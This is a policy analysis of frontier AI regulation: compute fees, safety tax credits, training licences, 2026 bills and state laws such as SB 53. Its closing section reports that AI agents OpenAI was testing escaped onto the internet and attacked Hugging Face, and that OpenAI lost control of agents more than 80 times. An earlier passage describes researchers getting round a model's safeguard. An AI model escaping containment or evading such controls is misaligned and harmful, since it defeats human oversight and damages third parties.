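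In the main scenario, the chance of a catastrophe over the period is 75 percent. Gan took this figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range, not as an estimate. The regulator wants to reduce the risk without cutting the services customers receive over the period by more than 11.5 percent.

If all the added safety compute comes from customers, the safety share can rise to 14.8 percent and the risk falls to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers the risk to 51 percent for the same loss of services, because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger.

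Taking compute from capability research delays dangerous capabilities and gives safety researchers more time to prepare. Each unit taken from capability research therefore reduces the danger by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. The compute should therefore come from capability research only if customers would get less than 63.5 percent of all compute at the end of the period. Above that share, the delay harms customers too much, and the compute should come from them now.

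This threshold depends on capability research's initial share of compute. If that share is above 64 percent, slowing research is the cheaper choice no matter how much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was for paying customers, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. Gan concludes that capability research should pay. However, that remainder includes compute for free users and Anthropic's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025.

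The threshold is also very sensitive to how customers value extra compute, ranging from 37 percent to far above 100 percent under different assumptions. It is more useful for identifying what a regulator should ask than as a rule.

A competing developer might not take compute for safety from the source that is best for society. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same scenario to three developers and raises the required safety share from 5 to 25 percent. Each developer responds by moving even more compute from customers into capability research, whose share rises from 50 to 75 percent, because better safety knowledge has made faster development less dangerous.

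The risk of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 percent. Under the formulas in Gan's model, it would have fallen to about 46 percent if capability research had stayed at half of all compute, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit. The model probably exaggerates this effect because its developers lose nothing by neglecting customers, while real developers need the revenue. Still, a safety floor may achieve less than expected even if every developer does all the required work.

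Limiting capability research reduces the risk much more in this model. If all three developers cut this research almost to zero, the risk falls to 6 percent. If only one does, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls only to 57 percent. A developer willing to slow down may therefore see little point in doing so alone. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan expects it to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

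*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists six possible rules for a single developer. One moves compute from customers to safety and leaves capability research unchanged. Another stops capability research and gives its compute to safety. Both require an inspector who can check that compute labelled as safety research is used for that purpose.

### Tax credits and government contracts

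Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes rewards instead of fees, partly because they face less political resistance in the United States. The main reward is a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for work on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed which projects they spent it on, and hundreds of new drugs followed. But the Act also gave these drugs seven years without direct competition, so the credit alone may not explain its success.

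AI developers may need a similar push. Arbel recalls that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the compute it had secured at the time, and says the team received 1 to 2 percent.

A tax credit can reduce how much of its own money a developer spends on safety while increasing total safety work. Suppose a developer spends 100 on safety, and a 20 percent credit leads it to spend 110. The government pays 22, so the developer's own contribution falls to 88. By a strict definition, the credit has crowded out 12 of voluntary spending, even though total safety spending has risen by 10. The drawback is that the government pays 22 for 10 of additional safety work.

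Arbel accepts that the most serious objection is the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research, and notes that many safety benchmarks improve just because models become more capable. He thinks it would be irrational for developers to go to great lengths to divert a modest subsidy into capability research. But with a 20 percent credit, a developer could gain $200 million without diverting anything, by relabelling as safety research $1 billion of work it already planned to do.

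Other rewards act through customers. Arbel suggests a tax credit of, say, 10 percent for businesses that buy AI services with a safety certificate, which would give foreign developers a reason to qualify too. The government could also favour safer developers in its own purchases, and give them faster security clearances and access to public data. These measures reward safety without anyone having to inspect a developer's research budget. But certification must cover the dangers that matter, because developers may neglect whatever it leaves out.

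Arbel also proposes medals and a public ranking. As evidence, he cites an American voluntary safety programme whose member workplaces have injury rates about 50 percent below their industry's average. But the programme only admits workplaces that are already safe, so much of the difference probably existed before they joined. Public recognition may still suit AI developers, whose researchers already compete for status.

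*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes that developers judged unsafe repay their tax benefits as a penalty, with the money funding public safety projects. This would discourage developers from claiming the benefits while neglecting safety elsewhere. It would also bring back the risk that they treat the repayment as the price of being unsafe.

### What the models take as given

None of these models measures what real developers spend on safety or how a fee changes that spending. They assume values for the speed gained by cutting corners, the risk of catastrophe and θ. They also hold motivation fixed, so a developer never resents a fee, treats it as permission or loses interest in voluntary safety work.

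The first example gives an idea of how much a loss of motivation could matter on top of the higher cost of compute. With a θ of 1.5, halving both uses of compute raises the chance of avoiding a disaster from 80 to 83 percent. If resentment or indifference then led the developer to cut its remaining safety compute by 29 percent, the chance would fall back to 80 percent. With a θ of 0.5, the higher cost alone lowers the chance to 77 percent, and the same 29 percent cut would lower it to 74 percent.

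## Licences for frontier compute

A fee on compute lets a developer train any model it can pay for. Under a licence, an authority must approve training before it starts and can later withdraw that approval. No jurisdiction appears to license frontier training runs. The European Union and several American states require tests or reports instead of permission, and China checks chatbots before public release, not before training. Predictions about how a licence would affect voluntary safety work therefore rest on draft laws, economic theory and the record of licences in other industries.

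### How a licence would work

A licence to train frontier models would probably work like this:

1. The law sets a threshold, usually the number of calculations used in training. A developer that plans a larger run needs a licence.
2. The developer applies, describing the run, its security and the tests it intends to carry out.
3. The authority refuses the application or grants it with conditions, such as a minimum standard of protection for the model's weights.
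4. The developer pays a fee.
5. Inspectors check that the developer is meeting the conditions.
6. The licence expires after a fixed period, and the developer applies to renew it.
7. The authority suspends or withdraws the licence if the developer breaks a condition or the danger turns out to be greater than expected.

A law could license more than training. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss a system that would require approval for training a model, publishing its weights and giving customers access to it on the developer's servers. They compare this system with the work of the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows a drug from early research until after it goes on sale. A law could also license the developer itself, or the independent verifiers that check developers' safety work.

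| What needs a licence | When the authority decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Before the model exists | Changing the plan is still cheap | Nobody can test the model yet |
| Developer | Before any frontier work, then at renewal | Covers security and models used only inside the company | One decision covers very different models |
| Release | After training | Inspectors can test the real model | Delay is expensive, and staff may already be using the model |
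| Verifier | Before it checks any developer | The government needs fewer experts of its own | The developer usually pays the body that judges it |

Mark and Scher argue for requiring permission in advance because governments usually act after a disaster, as the United States did when it created its aviation regulator after a mid-air collision in 1956. They warn that an AI system more capable than people might not leave a second chance. They think such a law could survive in American courts if Congress passed it, and see slow rule-making as the largest obstacle.

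### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, but Congress did not create one. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) quotes his request.

The heads of other AI companies made similar proposals in 2026. According to TechCentral, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in June for a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the legal power to block unsafe models. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street under government supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. If the tests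 proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the American market.

Hassabis expects developers to want to take part because being tested shows that a company matters. He called it a "prestige kind of asset". Such a scheme could increase voluntary effort by appealing to developers' concern for their image, although the prestige would probably fade once testing became compulsory and showed only that a model was large. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), doubts that the voluntary stage would achieve much. He says comparable international bodies for banking and financial crime worked because breaking their rules had real consequences.

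Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and divides their developers into three tiers. A "large" developer has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

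Under the bill, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement every year and paying a fee to cover the cost of the register. This resembles a licence, but the statement gives only the company's addresses, main owners and contacts, and the registration rules list no grounds for refusing a developer. The bill reserves licences for verifiers, which every very large developer would have to hire.

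The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the Secretary of Commerce could still suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding.

Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill in October. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* that the government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed an immediate threat of large-scale harm, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

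| Proposal | Date | Who could stop a model | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing agency | 2023 | A new federal agency | Not adopted |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | June 2026 | A federal agency | Proposed in an essay |
| Hassabis's standards body | July 2026 | Nobody at first, later the body itself | Proposed, with a target of starting by the end of 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | In the House, under revision |
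| Anthropic's draft bill | October 2026 | The government, with a judge's approval | Circulating among legislators |

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a report that Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democrat, was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. If the bill has not become law when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

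### The dispute of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that asked developers to let the government test their models. He had postponed a broader version in May (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials would decide whether the testing programme covered a model by using classified tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing".

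Later that month, the Commerce Department placed two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. Researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models from its competitors could do the same, but it had to switch off both models worldwide. The shutdown lasted two weeks according to TechCentral, or nearly three according to The Straits Times. Anthropic complained that the negotiations to end it had followed no rules or protocol.

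Dean Ball, who used to work on AI policy at the White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had created a licensing system in practice. Besides Fable 5, he cited OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which apparently only a few American companies could use because the government had asked OpenAI to limit access. Ball is affiliated with OpenAI, which stood to gain from lifting such limits, though he says the essay does not represent its views.

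The White House has the better legal case, since the order required nothing and the government used a separate power to stop Fable 5. But Ball's description fits in practice, because a developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight is unlikely to treat the next official request as optional.

Ball's more important complaint is that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it. He agreed that the dangers were serious, but expected the government to refuse every public release until it had a safety standard. This matters for voluntary effort because a company decides how much to spend on a test partly based on what it expects to gain. If approval is worth $1 billion and good tests raise the chance of getting it from 50 to 80 percent, the tests are worth $300 million to the company. If officials will refuse whatever the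 tests find, the company no longer has this reason to run them.

Licensing delays could also reduce voluntary safety work. Ball says that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so even short delays matter. A developer that used to hold back a finished model for a month of extra testing may be less willing to do so if government review has already delayed the release by a month. An authority could reduce this effect by reviewing the model while the developer runs its own tests.

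Ball also argues that developers can't improve their safeguards without seeing how the public uses a model. This is a good argument when a company can correct its safeguards after a mistake, but it is weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because one mistake might be enough to let that happen.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the government could now use export controls against any developer that became inconvenient. Hassabis's proposal would leave that power in place. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders, which developers could challenge at a hearing and in court.

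### A licence worth keeping

A licence can increase voluntary safety investment by giving a developer something to lose. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) makes this argument about banks. A bank that fails loses its charter, or permission to operate, which is valuable when the law protects the bank from competition. Keeley argued that growing competition made American charters less valuable and led banks to take more risk. He found that banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses, and that large uninsured depositors accepted lower interest from them.

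The same reasoning gives a simple condition for a developer. If cutting corners saves it an amount g, raises its chance of losing the licence by p, and the licence is worth L, cutting corners doesn't pay as long as

g < p·L

Suppose skipping some tests saves $200 million and raises the chance of losing the licence by 5 percentage points. If the licence is worth $10 billion, the expected loss is $500 million and the developer runs the tests. If new competitors reduce the licence's value to $3 billion, the expected loss falls to $150 million and skipping the tests becomes profitable.

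Whether a developer does more than its licence conditions require depends on the grounds for withdrawing the licence. If it can lose the licence only by breaking a written condition, it only needs to meet the conditions with a margin for error. If it can also lose the licence because its model proves dangerous, it has a reason to look for dangers that the conditions don't mention. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders depend on the danger itself, so they would give developers this incentive.

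A bank that fails loses its charter more or less automatically, but an AI authority has to choose to withdraw a licence, and it may hesitate if hospitals and government offices rely on the model. The Fable 5 shutdown showed that the American government was willing to act, but also how arbitrary such action could look. Arbitrary withdrawal weakens the incentive to behave well because good conduct no longer protects the licence and the licence is worth less. A licence that earns $1 billion a year will bring in $20 billion on average, ignoring interest, if its holder has a 5 percent chance each year of losing it for political reasons, but only $5 billion if that chance is 20 percent.

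Wheeler's experience at the FCC, which manages more than three million licences to use the airwaves, suggests another problem with valuable licences. He writes for Brookings that broadcasters used the wealth and political influence their licences gave them to weaken the public duties attached. He therefore sees licensing as a way to enrich established companies at the expense of competition. The profits from keeping competitors out, which in Keeley's account make a licence worth protecting, also pay for lobbying against its conditions. An authority would do better to let a licence's value come from access to a profitable market rather than from a limit on the number of holders.

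### Fewer licence holders

If fewer companies could train frontier models, those that remained might feel less pressure to hurry. In Gan's model, as in the race that Jensen and colleagues describe, a developer bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Each developer takes account of half the danger it adds when there are two equal developers, and a fifth when there are five.

Gan finds that each developer races harder as the number of developers grows, if the industry's total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If each newcomer adds a separate danger, each developer may slow down, but the total risk still rises in his examples. He also cites a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who show that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more developers, a larger share of those resources goes to speed.

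These results support limiting the speed of capability research more than limiting the number of developers. In Gan's main scenario, a common limit on capability research lengthens the race from 18 months to 69 and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. An authority could include such a limit in every licence and still admit any developer that met the conditions.

A fixed number of licences could speed up the race at first, as developers hurried to qualify before the licences ran out. It might also exclude a careful newcomer while protecting a careless company that entered earlier. Gan's model holds each developer's safety effort fixed, so it cannot show how less intense competition would affect voluntary safety spending.

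More openness could act like a speed limit. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common limit. He acknowledges that real developers publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing might help foreign competitors.

### Work that the licence does not test

A licence tends to favour the safety work that inspectors can measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employer rewards only one of a worker's two tasks, the worker shifts effort to it from the other, even if they care about the other as much as before.

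Suppose a developer has 60 safety researchers. It assigns 30 to dangers that a new licence will test for and 30 to other dangers, because it considers them equally important. The value of adding a researcher to either group is inversely proportional to the group's size. If the licence makes work on the tested dangers twice as valuable to the company, the best division becomes 40 researchers on the tested dangers and 20 on the others. The developer still employs 60 safety researchers, but a third fewer work on the untested dangers.

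The American proposals leave different risks untested. Trump's programme covers only cyberattacks. Hassabis would test for cyber and biological dangers and for deception by AI systems acting on their own. The FRONTIER Act concentrates on single incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so slower harms, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, would probably get less attention.

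Holmström and Milgrom's theory suggests either weakening the reward for the measured task or giving the two tasks to different people. A licence is hard to weaken as a reward, because a developer either has one or doesn't. But the developer could keep some researchers away from licence work, and the authority could ask for evidence that they still had time and compute for their own questions.

Keeping the tests secret is another way to stop developers from preparing only for them, but it could make Ball's problem worse. Developers who know neither the questions nor the required standard cannot tell which work would help them pass. School examiners usually publish the syllabus and keep the questions secret. An AI authority could similarly announce which dangers it tests for and how much protection it expects, while changing the individual tests each time.

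A pass mark can also discourage safety work beyond what it requires. A developer that expects to pass comfortably gains no licensing benefit from making its model safer, unless the authority publishes grades or gives the best performers longer licences.

### Staying below the threshold

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a law applies above 10^26 calculations and a developer had planned a training run of 1.2 × 10^26. If performance grows with the square root of compute, as in the earlier example of a race, stopping just below the threshold lowers the model's performance by only about 9 percent. The developer may accept that loss to avoid months of applications and inspections.

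Training a smaller model to stay under the threshold is not always a bad result, because a smaller model may be less dangerous, but it is bad if the developer saves compute by cutting safety training. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards the threshold. This stops a developer from evading the threshold by training a small model and enlarging it afterwards, but it also counts training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that has used 97 percent of the allowance has a reason to skip safety training that would use another 5 percent. A law could avoid this by exempting safety training, if inspectors could tell it apart from training that makes the model more capable.

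Progress in training methods makes any fixed compute threshold less meaningful. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about 400 percent more efficient each year. Taken literally, this means a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take only a fifth as many next year and fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, developers keep using more compute, so the threshold also catches models that are no longer near the frontier. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could exempt models that have fallen behind the frontier but could not cover capable models trained with less compute.

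Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, partly because developers update their models almost every week. The FRONTIER Act partly does this through its spending and revenue tiers, but a laboratory that spent $5 billion on AI development and sold almost nothing would not count as a large developer. It would not have to register, publish a safety framework or hire a verifier, but it would still have to report serious incidents and obey emergency orders. A company with few customers also has little reputation to protect, so its voluntary safety effort would depend mostly on its founders and staff.

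Wheeler objects more broadly that people can download smaller models for free and modify them without permission. He compares this with pirate radio. One illegal station that the FCC closed consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He wants a new federal agency to set standards for what AI systems do, whoever makes them. His objection is strong for fraud or fake videos, which need only a modest model, and weaker for dangers that first appear in the most expensive models. But it becomes stronger as free models gain the same abilities, because withdrawing a licence does not remove the copies that thousands of people already have.

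### Forms, deadlines and rising standards

The people who know enough to complete a licence application are often the ones who would otherwise be testing models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would normally have at least nine recurring tasks a year: two verifier assessments, one compliance audit, four reports on the risks of using its models internally, one review of its safety framework and one renewal of its registration. It would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model. After every assessment, it would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to fix any problems, and 30 days to report to the government.

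Invented staffing figures illustrate why the same paperwork could displace much more of a smaller developer's voluntary work. If each of the nine tasks took four people three weeks, they would use 108 working weeks a year, or about 2 percent of the time of a safety team of 100. A developer in the tier below, with seven of the tasks and a safety team of ten, would lose 17.5 percent of the team's time. Large developers can also hire lawyers and clerks to do much of the paperwork, while a small safety team may have to do it all.

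Some of these tasks would improve safety. An audit might find that a developer had quietly stopped running a test it had promised. Having to state on a form what would make the company cancel a training run could also force managers to discuss a question they had avoided.

Renewal raises a different problem, which economists call the ratchet effect. Workers have a reason to hold back if they expect that exceeding a target will raise next year's target. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year, and developers would have to explain how they incorporate widely accepted industry practices. A developer that invented an expensive new test might therefore be required to run it a few years later.

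The prospect of a new test becoming a licence condition could discourage a developer from running the test or telling others about it. It could instead encourage the developer to do both if it had already paid to create the test and competitors would now have to spend money catching up. An authority could make this more likely by promising the developer that the test would not become a condition of its own licence for a few years.

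### Licences for verifiers

If a developer chooses and pays its verifier, the verifier has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits, so the licence would be the main thing they stood to lose.

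Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped develop this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a law. It also wants the government to be able to make developers fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. A good verifier could affect a developer's voluntary effort like the informative praise in Deci's experiments, because an outside expert who finds a real weakness gives researchers something useful to work on.

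But a verifier that fears losing its licence may list every minor weakness, so that nobody can later accuse it of missing one. The developer would then have two weeks to answer each point, and its safety staff would have less time to pursue their own questions. Revocation also depends on someone noticing that an approved model was unsafe. If severe accidents are rare, a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years.

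*Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, addresses the risk that competing private regulators will lower their standards to win business. It proposes dynamic licences, under which people's experience of AI systems determines when the rules are enforced. The aim is a separating equilibrium, in which developers of harmful and harmless models behave differently enough for others to tell them apart.

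The proposal relies on a statistical method called testing by betting. An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose a licence allows a model to cause harm in at most 1 percent of uses. An inspector starts with $1 of imaginary money and bets against the model each time someone checks a use. Her money doubles if the use was harmful and shrinks by about 1 percent if it was not. These odds are fair if the true rate is exactly 1 percent, because

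0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 1

If the model meets the standard, the chance that she reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she keeps betting. If it causes harm in 3 percent of uses, she should reach $20 after roughly 270 checks, and the authority could then suspend the licence. This test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, whereas an ordinary statistical test requires the number of checks to be fixed in advance.

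Such a licence could preserve some voluntary effort that a fixed standard would discourage. A developer that made its model safer than the rules required would face less risk of a false alarm, and customers would have evidence of its care. But the method needs many observed outcomes, so it could work for harmful medical advice or faulty code and not for a pandemic, where the harm would be done before enough cases could be observed.

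### Opting in for protection from lawsuits

Ball's 2025 framework, written while he was a fellow at Fathom, would make certification voluntary rather than require developers to hold a licence. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and developers could choose which body to use. In return for certification, people harmed when a customer misused a developer's model could no longer sue the developer for damages.

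Joining would be voluntary, so the work a developer did to qualify would still count as voluntary safety investment. Developers might also resent the inspections less than compulsory ones, as in Kessler and Leider's experiment, where a minimum that both players had chosen did no harm. Ball adds that a private body could pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law by sharing it directly.

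The drawback is that joining removes the threat of lawsuits, which is itself a reason to invest in safety. Suppose this threat leads a developer to spend 60 a year on preventing misuse. Once the developer joins, the certifying body's standard replaces the threat. The developer's spending would rise if the standard required 80, and would fall if it required 40, unless the developer had other reasons to spend more. Competition between certifying bodies could push the standard down, and Ball recognises this danger and includes safeguards against it.

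The public loses less by giving up lawsuits where the possible damage is greatest. A developer worth $10 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such a disaster. A demanding certificate could do more to prevent one. But a start-up with few assets also has little to fear from lawsuits, so it has little to gain from joining the scheme. If the least careful developers stay out, the scheme cannot raise the lowest level of safety in the industry.

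## What AI developers did as promises became law

In 2025 and 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union turned some of AI developers' voluntary safety practices into legal duties. This period shows what developers did when breaking a published safety promise became illegal, but not how they respond to licensing or fees, because no training licences were in force and the new fees in New York and Illinois do not start until January 2027. Competition, accidents, more capable models and the threat of further laws also affected developers during this period.

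### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer must:

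- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- review the framework at least once a year, and publish its reasons within 30 days if it makes a material change
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model
- regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

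SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them, so in effect each developer sets its own. A developer that promised one weak test a year could largely comply by running it.

The legislature noted in the Act that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. Much of this work therefore became mandatory when the law took effect, without any developer doing less of it. The Act encourages but does not require developers to disclose more than is usual in the industry.

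According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties under the law, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. An earlier version allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Anthropic supported the bill, and several technology trade groups opposed it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states' requirements for frameworks and release reports are identical. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new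 state office can add reporting rules.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer is following its framework and meeting the law's rules for frameworks. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. It sets stricter rules for the most capable ones, whose developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report incidents. These developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which commits them to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not to proceed with a model that exceeds that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only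 the chapter on safety and security.

| Law | Starts | Outside audit | Charge to developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Yearly, from 2028 | Fee with disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million |
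| EU AI Act | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Outside evaluation in most cases, under the code | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 percent would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### The first fees

New York's fee funds its regulatory office and is not a charge for training a model. Large developers must file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a pro rata share of the office's costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that companies must file the statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)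 describes a similar statement in Illinois, also with a fee.

These charges are close to the flat fee that funds a regulator, which is the kind developers are least likely to treat as permission to take risks. They will probably also be small. If New York's office cost $10 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1.25 million. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. If voluntary safety work fell in 2027, a charge of that size would be unlikely to have caused it.

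### Why an enforceable promise may be a modest one

A published safety promise can win a developer credit with customers, recruits and legislators, but breaking it is costly. Let B be what the promise is worth to the developer, f the chance that the developer breaks it and K the cost of doing so. The promise is worth making if

B > f·K

Before SB 53, K was mostly embarrassment. The law adds fines, investigations and the risk that a court will read the developer's internal emails.

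In an invented example, a developer can make a modest promise or an ambitious one. The modest promise is worth $2 million to the developer, which has a 1 percent chance of breaking it. The ambitious promise is worth $10 million, but the developer has a 30 percent chance of breaking it. Spending $3 million on extra safety work would lower that chance to 10 percent.

| Developer's expected gain ($ million) | Modest promise | Ambitious promise, no extra work | Ambitious promise, extra work |
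|---|---|---|---|
| A breach costs 10 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| A breach costs 35 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| A breach costs 100 | 1.0 | −20.0 | −3.0 |

If a breach costs $10 million, the developer makes the ambitious promise and skips the work. At $35 million it makes the same promise and does the work, so enforcement makes its models safer. At $100 million it switches to the modest promise and does no extra work. In this example, models are safest when a breach costs between $15 million and about $56 million.

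California's fine alone would raise the cost of one breach from $10 million to $11 million, which changes nothing here. The wider consequences of a breach matter more but are hard to predict.

Developers can also avoid a breach by weakening a promise before they break it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows a developer to weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes ambitious promises less risky for developers but also less valuable to the public, although it does leave a dated record of each time a developer lowers its standard.

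Companies can also avoid being held to a promise by wording it vaguely. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards sounds demanding but is hard to break. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it does not extend that exception to the company's duty to comply with its own framework. Lawyers therefore have a reason to remove precise commitments from the framework, even if the researchers who wrote them intend to keep them.

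### The first alleged breach

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without them.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for the ability, so it relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, replied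 that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

California's Attorney General would not say whether his office was investigating. The case shows other developers that ambiguity can serve as a defence. OpenAI wrote the framework before SB 53 became law, so the case does not show that it made its promise vague on purpose.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it until the company changes the plan.

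### Promises outside the framework

A much bigger case, based on older laws, followed in November. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test such models under strict control and constant oversight, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

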